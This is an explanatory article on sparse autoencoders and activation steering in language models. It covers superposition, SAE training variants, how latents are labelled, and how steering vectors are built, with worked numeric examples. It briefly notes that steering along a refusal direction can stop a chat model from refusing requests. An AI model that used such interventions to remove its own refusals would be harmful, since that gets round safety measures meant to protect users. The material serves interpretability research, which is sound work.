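# Sparse autoencoders and activation steering: how they work and how far they carry over to larger models and other architectures

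## Activations, features and directions inside a neural network

Sparse autoencoders and activation steering both work with the internal numbers of a neural network, usually a large language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rebuild those numbers using only a few of its many units at a time. They hope each unit will match something a person can recognise, such as French text or a security flaw in code. Activation steering adds a chosen direction to the same numbers while the model runs to change what it writes, for example to make its replies gloomier or to stop it refusing requests.

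Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish researchers who take a network apart and then ask what the pieces do from those who start with a human concept and look for the piece that matches it. SAEs are a tool for the first approach, while steering usually follows the second. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that nearly all the development and testing has happened on transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. How much would carry over to a much larger model, or to one built differently, is a separate question.

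### One token's path through a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. Given the text "The capital of France is", the model first looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers), typically with a few thousand entries. It is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to.

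A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between tokens. For the token "is", each attention head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from that token and from each earlier one. It turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, then averages the tokens' value vectors using those weights. This lets information about "France" reach the position of "is". The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each one, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in the long list is the output of one neuron. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) counts 239,616 neurons in Gemma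 2 2B, a small model from Google.

Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer comes down to two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

The residual stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for that token (it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results). A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and "Paris" should have one of the highest.

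An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one token, such as the residual stream after layer 12 or the output of a feed-forward block. An SAE takes activations as input, and steering alters them. Steering is easy to carry out because layers add their outputs to the residual stream. A later layer receives only the sum, with no separate record of which part came from an earlier layer and which part a researcher added.

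### Why researchers looked beyond single neurons

Neurons were the natural place to look for features, which are properties that the model itself is thought to represent, such as "this text is in French". The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with the axes that correspond to individual neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because the model would behave identically if every vector in the stream were rotated and the opposite rotation were built into the weights that read from it.

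In image networks, some neurons match a feature cleanly. For example, the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, contain neurons that detect curves. Such clean neurons seem to be rare in large language models, according to Elhage and colleagues. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic only if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and intervening on it changes the model's behaviour on both. A person who sees a polysemantic neuron fire cannot tell which concept triggered it, and switching the neuron off disturbs several things at once.

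A neuron that seems to detect one thing may still matter little to the model's predictions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that detect French text. Deleting such a neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion, even though the larger model's neuron still detected French. The survey also cites Bolukbasi and colleagues, who examined the texts that most strongly activate a neuron. They found coherent themes about as often for random directions as for real neurons, so a coherent set of examples is weak evidence that a neuron has a particular meaning.

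Neurons have regained some support as a unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, and they needed no more neurons than SAE units to do so.

### Superposition

Elhage and colleagues proposed the superposition hypothesis to explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

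Shi and colleagues work through a case with three features in two dimensions, which is enough to show the mechanism. Three arrows of length one, A, B and C, represent the features. They start at the same point on a page and are 120 degrees apart. Adding a feature's arrow to the stored vector stores that feature. Reading it back means taking the dot product of the stored vector with that arrow and replacing negative results with zero. The dot product of any two different arrows is −½.

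| Features present, at strength 1 | Raw readings for A, B, C | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is present alone can be read back exactly, while two present together each come back at half strength. When all three are present, their arrows cancel, and no method of reading can distinguish the result from having no features present. The scheme is useful only if features are sparse, so that few of them are present together, and if the network can tolerate some interference when they are.

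Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers said it was very unclear what would generalise from these toy networks to real ones.

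Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features even though the features don't overlap. Polysemantic neurons also appear in networks that have more dimensions than they need. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model, so the role of superposition is still unclear. Interpretable SAE units don't prove superposition either. Barez and colleagues note that the method can find such units even where there is no superposition.

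### The linear representation hypothesis

Superposition assumes that features are directions. That idea goes back to word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researcher Chris Olah restated it as two testable properties.

If a direction represents a feature, the vector's length along that direction represents the feature's intensity, so lengthening the vector should strengthen the feature without turning it into a different one. What intensity means depends on the feature. For loudness or weight, the length may track the degree of the property. For a person or a place, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests reading the length as the strength of the evidence that the text concerns that person or place.

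Combination is addition. A text that is both informal and about feedback should have an activation containing the sum of the two vectors. Written out, an activation h is approximately

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where each d is a feature's direction and each a is its strength. Adding two steering vectors ought then to produce both effects and no unrelated third one. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, has built steering vectors that break both rules.

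Neither property requires a feature to be a single line. In the best-known example from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle. Olah argues that such a shape still counts as linear if it scales and adds as a linear feature should. Circles may not be a separate kind of feature, since *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that they can emerge when a network compresses one-dimensional features.

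A harder problem is that the scope of the hypothesis is unclear. The strong version, that all features are linear, has counterexamples, while the weak version, that some are, is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can dismiss any failed case as a feature that isn't linear. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, conclude that a claim of linearity makes sense only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. Small changes in any of these can greatly affect the result. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75% on one set of king-and-queen analogies and under 30% on a broader set. Researchers studying a model trained on the board game Othello used a linear classifier to predict from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece, and the classifier was right only 62–75%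 of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when it predicted whether the piece was "mine" or "yours" instead.

### Reading a model and changing it

That Othello classifier is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property they have named in advance. An SAE also takes activations as input, but researchers don't specify which properties it should detect. Its units are called latents. Each latent has its own direction, and the full set of directions is called the SAE's dictionary. Steering and ablation instead change the activations as the model runs. Steering adds a vector to them, while ablation removes something, for example by setting a neuron to zero or to its average value.

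Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a representation forms and whether the model uses it. Reading a representation from the activations can establish only that it forms. Shi and colleagues show that in a suitable untrained network with random weights, a linear readout can recover whether both inputs in any given pair are on. A probe can therefore succeed on information that no later layer uses.

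Intervention is better evidence of use, but it doesn't fully show how a model represents a concept. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that makes chat models refuse or stop refusing requests. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal in other places or in other ways. The two kinds of method overlap in practice, because a latent's direction can serve as a steering vector.

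### What can carry over, and to what

Saying that SAEs or steering "carry over" to another model can mean that the recipe, its settings, the trained tool or the finding carries over. The recipe is the procedure, such as collecting activations and training an SAE on them, or averaging the activations from each of two contrasting sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. The settings include which layer to use, how many latents the SAE has, how many of them may be active at once, and how much of the steering vector to add. The trained tool is a particular dictionary or steering vector. The finding is a conclusion about the model, for instance that a single direction controls refusal.

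A recipe may work on every model that researchers try but need new settings each time. The trained tool is the hardest to carry over. A vector with 2,000 entries cannot be added to a residual stream with 4,000. Matching lengths would not be enough, because the residual stream has no privileged axes and there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to share any. Researchers would first have to learn a mapping between the two spaces.

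Whether a finding carries over to another model depends on how similar separately trained networks become. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models learn similar algorithms, from strong universality, in which their internal representations converge. The evidence for the weak form is better, and measurements supporting the strong form have proved fragile. If only the weak form holds, a finding could recur across models, but the direction behind it would have to be located again in each one. Training data may matter too. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on GPT-J and OLMo 7B in which relations that appear often in the training text, such as country and capital, had a linear form, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, did not.

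The target model can differ in size, family or architecture. A larger model of the same family has more layers, a wider residual stream or both, and usually has similar training data. A model from another family, such as Llama, Gemma or Qwen, has a different developer, training data, token vocabulary and training methods, but it is typically still a transformer with a residual stream. These differences often occur together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a method to fail.

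Changing the architecture changes the computation. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, replaces the feed-forward block with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in such a layer. The model still has a residual stream, but a vector added to it at one layer may change which experts are selected in later layers. The vector's effect on the output then combines its direct effect with the effect of using different experts. Elhage and colleagues predicted that these models would show less superposition, and Shi and colleagues found no direct test of that prediction.

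A state-space model, such as Mamba, replaces attention with a fixed-size state that it updates token by token. It cannot access earlier tokens individually, so the state must carry any information it uses from them. Mamba's layers still add their outputs to a residual stream, where SAEs and steering can be applied as in a transformer, but this stream is separate from the state that carries information between tokens.

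## How a sparse autoencoder splits activations into features

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a much longer list of numbers. Each number is the strength of one latent, and nearly all of them are zero. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to vision research in the 1990s, when neuroscientists represented photographs of nature as sparse combinations of basic patterns and found that these patterns resembled the ones that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

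### Encoder, decoder and loss

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, computes the latent strengths:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here x is the activation, W_enc is a matrix with one row per latent, and b_enc holds one adjustable number per latent, called a bias. Multiplying x by W_enc takes the dot product of x with every row. Adding the bias gives each latent's pre-activation, which is large when x points in roughly the same direction as that latent's row. The function f then sets most pre-activations to zero. In the simplest SAEs, f is ReLU, which sets only the negative ones to zero.

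The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one latent's decoder direction. If 40 latents are active, the reconstruction x̂ is the fixed vector b_dec plus 40 directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength. The linear representation hypothesis predicts this kind of weighted sum, but training has to find the directions.

Training adjusts both matrices and both sets of biases to minimise a loss:

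loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty S for using many latents, weighted by λ. Early SAEs used the L1 norm, which is the sum of the latent strengths, because gradient descent cannot directly minimize the number of active latents. That number stays the same under almost any tiny change to the weights, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

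A sparse autoencoder can halve its L1 penalty without changing its reconstruction or activating fewer latents, by halving every latent strength and doubling every decoder column. Researchers usually prevent this by holding every decoder column at length one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead multiplied each strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder column.

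Older dictionary-learning methods have no encoder and search for the best z separately for every activation, which is too slow for billions of activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, also worried that a powerful search could extract information from the activations that the model's own layers cannot reach. They preferred an encoder with one matrix and a ReLU, which is about as powerful as a feed-forward block.

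### A worked example

The three arrows from the earlier superposition example can serve as the decoder directions of a small SAE:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The encoder uses the same three directions as its rows, the biases are zero, and f is ReLU.

| Activation x | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | Latent strengths z | Reconstruction x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₁ = (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0), exact |
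| d₁ + d₂ = (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | (¼, √3/4), half the length |

ReLU removes the interference in the first row but cannot restore the strength the pair of features loses in the second. Doubling the encoder's weights would restore it, but every feature that occurs alone would then be reconstructed at twice its strength.

How training settles this conflict depends on how often features occur together, and the encoder works well only when they rarely do. Suppose every feature has strength 1 and every token contains either one feature or two. If a tenth of the tokens contain two, multiplying the encoder's weights by about 1.03 gives the lowest average squared error, and single features are reconstructed almost exactly. If half the tokens contain two, the best multiplier is 1.2, which makes single features 20% too strong and pairs 40% too weak.

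The loss needs its sparsity penalty to separate combinations of directions that rebuild an activation equally well. The three directions add up to zero, so the strengths (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (5, 5, 4) all rebuild d₁ + d₂ with zero squared error. Their L1 norms are 2, 5 and 14, so the penalty is lowest for the first, the only one of the three that leaves a latent at zero. Whenever a dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, many combinations fit equally well, and researchers have to assume that the model uses the sparsest one.

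### A training run and its settings

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) describe a typical small run in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. They fed web text into GPT-2 Small in sequences of up to 128 tokens and recorded the residual stream at layer 8. The SAE encoded and decoded these activations in batches of 4,096. For each batch, an optimiser changed the SAE's weights slightly to reduce the average loss, while the language model's weights stayed fixed. The run ended after one billion tokens, or about 244,000 updates.

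The researchers have to choose four main settings:

- **Layer.** Templeton and colleagues took the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected abstract features there, and because the residual stream has fewer entries than a feed-forward layer has neurons, which makes training cheaper. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, went three quarters of the way into GPT-2 Small. They wanted a layer with many features that was not yet specialised for predicting the next token.
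- **Width.** Bussmann and colleagues tried 3,072 to 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small, which is four to 32 times the length of its residual stream. A wider dictionary has room for rarer features, but the computing cost grows with the width multiplied by the number of training steps.
- **Sparsity.** They aimed for an L0 of 16, 32 or 64. More active latents give a better reconstruction but leave a person with more to interpret on every token.
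- **Tokens.** Bricken and colleagues found that training on more data made latents seem sharper and easier to interpret, and settled on eight billion activations.

Some of these numbers mean little outside the run they came from. For instance, Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5 after rescaling the activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. The same λ would have a different effect on activations at a different scale.

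L0 measures how sparse the result is, and explained variance measures how accurate it is. To test whether the reconstruction preserves the information the language model uses, researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They often report this as loss recovered, a scale on which a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and replacing the activation with zeros scores 0%. Gao and colleagues object that zeros in the residual stream do so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores high. They also point out that an SAE could excel at both sparsity and reconstruction and still be useless. With unlimited width, it could give every possible activation its own latent, activate one latent per token, and reveal nothing about the structure of the activations.

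Many latents also die during training, meaning that they never or almost never activate. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed at zero for ten million tokens. In a ReLU SAE, a latent whose pre-activation is always negative has no effect on the loss, so gradient descent doesn't change it. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset such latents to point towards activations the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues added a second loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. They also initialized each encoder row as a copy of the matching decoder column. Up to 90% of their latents died without these measures, but with them only 7% died in their largest SAE, which was trained on GPT-4 activations.

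### What the variants repair

The L1 penalty also lowers the activations of latents that stay active. Suppose one latent, with activation z, has to reconstruct a feature of strength 1. The loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the minimum is at z = ½, an example from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024). This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage. It makes the reconstruction less accurate without making it sparser, since one latent is active either way.

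For each latent, a Gated SAE computes a gate that determines whether the latent is active and a magnitude that determines how strongly. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pulls the magnitudes down. In tests on models with up to seven billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs to reach the same reconstruction quality. The L1 SAEs had 50% more latents in total, to offset the extra compute needed to train the Gated SAEs.

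Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is squared error alone. This avoids shrinkage and lets researchers choose L0 directly instead of training repeatedly with different values of λ.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses the JumpReLU activation function, which gives each latent its own threshold. It sets pre-activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. A threshold is useful because a latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive when its feature is absent, and ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the bias would remove them but would also reduce every correct activation by the same amount. The thresholds are hard to train because a tiny shift in one usually leaves the loss unchanged. The researchers estimated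 the missing gradient from the few pre-activations very close to the threshold, which also let them penalise the number of active latents directly. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs at equal sparsity, and at least as accurately as TopK.

A drawback of TopK is that it uses the same number of latents for every token, even when there is little to represent. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda's BatchTopK instead keeps the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n tokens, so the number can vary from token to token. The table below applies each rule to invented pre-activations for four latents on two tokens.

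| Rule | Token 1: 5, 3, 0.4, 0.2 | Token 2: 2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5, 3, 0.4, 0.2 | 2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 2, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds at 1 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 5, 3, 0.4, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

A BatchTopK SAE activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Most of the single-latent tokens were the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so a token's latents do not depend on the other tokens in the batch. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every k tested, but it damaged the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did only at k = 16.

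Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem, which is the choice of concepts that the latents represent. The sparsity penalty rewards an SAE for covering each token with as few latents as possible. A wide SAE may therefore replace one latent for punctuation with separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks, which is called feature splitting. It may also merge two independent properties, such as "red" and "triangle", into one latent for red triangles, or leave gaps in a general latent where a more specific one has taken over (feature absorption). Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several nested dictionaries at once and add up their errors:

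loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from only the first m latents, and m runs through a list of increasing sizes. (The full loss also includes a small term against dead latents.) The earliest latents appear in every reconstruction and have to work without the later ones, so they tend to learn general concepts and leave the details to the rest. On Gemma 2 2B this reduced merging and absorption, at a small cost in reconstruction. It does not make training repeatable, though. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nothing in the method guarantees that the same useful latents will reappear in another run.

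L1 SAEs now serve mainly as a baseline. *Llama Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, uses TopK, and Google's Gemma Scope collections use JumpReLU. Newer designs such as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still use BatchTopK. Barez and colleagues warn that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably make an SAE more useful for other tasks. Most of the evidence comes from Llama and Gemma models, so it is unclear whether the variants would rank the same way in other model families.

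### Transcoders and crosscoders

Transcoders and crosscoders are variants of the SAE with different inputs and outputs. A transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output, so its latents describe what the block computes and not just what an activation contains. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as SAEs. A crosscoder reads activations from several layers, computes one shared set of latents, and rebuilds each layer with a separate decoder. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which they marked as preliminary. A crosscoder can also read from two models instead of two layers, to find what the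 models share and where they differ. Both uses have had problems. In standard crosscoders, according to *fmxcoders*, only one or two layers on average drive each latent's activation. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that latents exclusive to one of two models tend to be polysemantic and active on many tokens, which makes them hard to interpret.

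### How latents get their labels

Training produces latents that have numbers but no labels. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and look for what they have in common. Since a dictionary may hold millions of latents, a language model usually reads these passages and writes the description.

A second step scores the description. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a method from OpenAI in which a language model sees only the description and predicts how active the latent will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five latents in one of their dictionaries show how uneven the results were:

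| GPT-4's description of the latent | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

A description can score highly even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored highly because it covered every case where the latent was active, even though it also predicted activity on every other "stop". They expect the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

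Templeton and colleagues tested whether the concept in a latent's description is present whenever the latent is active. They gave Claude 3 Opus about 1,000 passages on which a latent was active and asked it to rate each from 0, where the description was irrelevant, to 3, where it cleanly matched the highlighted text. They found it much harder to measure the reverse, whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present, because that requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept.

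Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 138 studies for *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, treat a latent's label as a hypothesis. They grade support for a label as weak if it rests on a few selected passages, and moderate if the label predicts the latent's activity on new passages, including some where the latent should be inactive. Strong support requires tests on near misses, such as a passage about a different suspension bridge for a latent labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", and evidence that the label does not fit similar latents equally well.

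None of these scores measures what the latent does to the model's output. To test that, researchers change the latent's strength from z to z′ and add the difference to the activation:

x′ = x + (z′ − z)d

where d is the latent's decoder direction. Writing the edit this way keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If researchers replaced x with an edited reconstruction instead, they could not tell the effect of the edit from the effect of the reconstruction error.

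### The first demonstrations

In autumn 2023, two groups showed that the method works on very small language models. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters. In early layers, their latents had much higher description scores than the directions found by older statistical methods such as principal component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one. The researchers suspected that either SAEs or the automated descriptions work less well there.

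One of their latents was active almost only on apostrophes. Removing its contribution from the residual stream mainly lowered the model's prediction of "s" as the next token, as expected for a latent involved in writing "let's" or "Bob's". They also tested sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". Changing a few latents shifted the prediction to another name, and this took fewer changes than with principal components.

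Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, worked with a transformer that had a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron was polysemantic, responding to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They had first tried to train models without superposition, but gave up when they found that neurons could be polysemantic even then. They explain this with an example in which a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model can predict that feature's token with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens for the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls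 to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

"Towards Monosemanticity" decomposed an already trained model using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents, and mostly analyzed one with 4,096. It argued that the typical latent in that SAE was interpretable and that some latents, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences, were specific and had no matching neuron. It left open whether the model is really composed of such features or whether they are only a convenient description.

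In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Dead latents made up 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million in use.

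The best-known latent, number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. It was also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. When the researchers held the latent at ten times its highest natural value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the direction affects what the model writes, but it reveals little about the latent's role in ordinary text because the value was so extreme.

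Another latent was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme code and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Raising its activation made Claude report an error in code that had none. Lowering it on faulty code made Claude give the output the code would have produced without the bug.

These were hand-picked cases, so the researchers also compared random latents with random neurons. For 82% of latents sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent's activity, so most of these latents did not simply duplicate earlier neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote and tested descriptions for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, and the latent descriptions predicted activity significantly better. The researchers acknowledged that their dictionaries were incomplete and that they had no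 rigorous way to check whether the latents faithfully captured the model's computations.

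## How activation steering changes a model's behaviour

In the Golden Gate experiment, researchers steered Claude along a direction they had found with an SAE. Most steering needs no SAE, because they can compute a direction from examples of a behaviour, such as writing formally or sounding cheerful.

### The basic procedure

The most common steering vector is a difference of means. Researchers make and use one in four steps:

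1. They collect two sets of texts that differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible, such as cheerful and gloomy answers to the same questions.
2. They run the model on each text and record the activation at one layer, either at a single token or averaged over several.
3. They average the activations within each set and subtract the second average from the first.
4. While the model answers a new prompt, they add the resulting vector, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the residual stream at chosen tokens.

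In symbols:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

h′ = h + αv

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two cheerful answers give (3, 1) and (5, 1), which average to (4, 1), and two gloomy ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3), which average to (1, 2). The steering vector is the difference between these averages, v = (3, −1). If a new prompt produces the activation (2, 2), adding 0.5v moves it to (3.5, 1.5), closer to the cheerful examples. A coefficient of −0.5 moves it to (0.5, 2.5), closer to the gloomy ones. Steering doesn't change the model's weights.

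The subtraction cancels anything the two sets share, such as the topic of the questions, but not other differences between them. If the cheerful answers also happen to be longer, v will partly be a direction for length.

The contrast can be between almost any two groups of examples. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses German and English prompts. According to a summary by the Bau Lab, Lucchetti and Guha edited code, without changing what it does, until a model mispredicted a variable's type. They then steered the model back to the right answer. Vectors made from Python code also corrected mistakes in TypeScript, and vice versa.

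### Ways to obtain the vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built each steering vector from a single pair of prompts. For example, they ran a model on "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added the scaled difference to the activations at the start of a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. The researchers tried various pairs before choosing which to publish, and for each they printed the most compelling of three completions. Their examples therefore show that a single pair can be enough to steer a model, but not how often this works.

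A single pair of prompts also carries a lot of noise. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averages over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter that matches the target behaviour and the other with the letter that matches its opposite. The researchers record the activation at that letter, "A" or "B". The two activations therefore differ by letter as well as by behaviour, and the effect of the letter cancels out in the average only if "A" and "B" are each the desired answer about equally often.

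For behaviours with no obvious opposite, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) subtracts the average activation on a sample of general text.

Researchers can also train a probe to separate the two sets and use its weights as the steering vector, which gives a different direction. In the two-dimensional example, a probe that keeps its boundary as far as possible from both sets would use the vertical line where the first entry equals 2. Its weights point along (1, 0), because the first entry alone separates the sets. The difference of means also lowers the second entry, because that entry differs between the sets on average. The direction that best detects a behaviour may therefore not be the best one for steering the model towards it.

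With an SAE, researchers can pick a latent and use its decoder direction as the steering vector. They may choose the latent by its label or, if they have examples, by how well its activity separates them. This works only if someone has trained an SAE on the relevant layer of the model and its dictionary contains a suitable latent.

Gradient descent skips the question of what the activations look like and optimises the output directly. Researchers start from an arbitrary vector, add it while the model processes a prompt, and adjust it to make a desired reply more probable:

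loss(v) = −log P(desired reply | prompt, with v added)

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, credits Subramani and colleagues with finding vectors this way in 2022. Hewitt argues that such vectors steer better than differences of means and do less damage to the text. His experiment also shows that a vector may steer successfully but reveal little about the model. He trained one direction that steers towards four unrelated tasks, depending on which of four coefficients he applies. A researcher who tried only one coefficient could easily have thought the direction represented a single concept.

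Researchers have not established which steering method is best. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, favour the difference of means over probe weights and principal components. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. For the same side effects, methods that learn an intervention by gradient descent generally produced more of the target behaviour than differences of means or SAE directions. But the difference of means needed less data, keeping a relatively large share of its effect with only a few examples.

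### Function vectors

A steering vector can also determine which task a model performs. If a prompt lists several countries with their capitals and ends with a new country, a language model will usually supply the capital. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task that such examples demonstrate. They identified these heads by intervening on them and measuring the effect on the answer. They call the sum of the heads' average outputs a function vector. Adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

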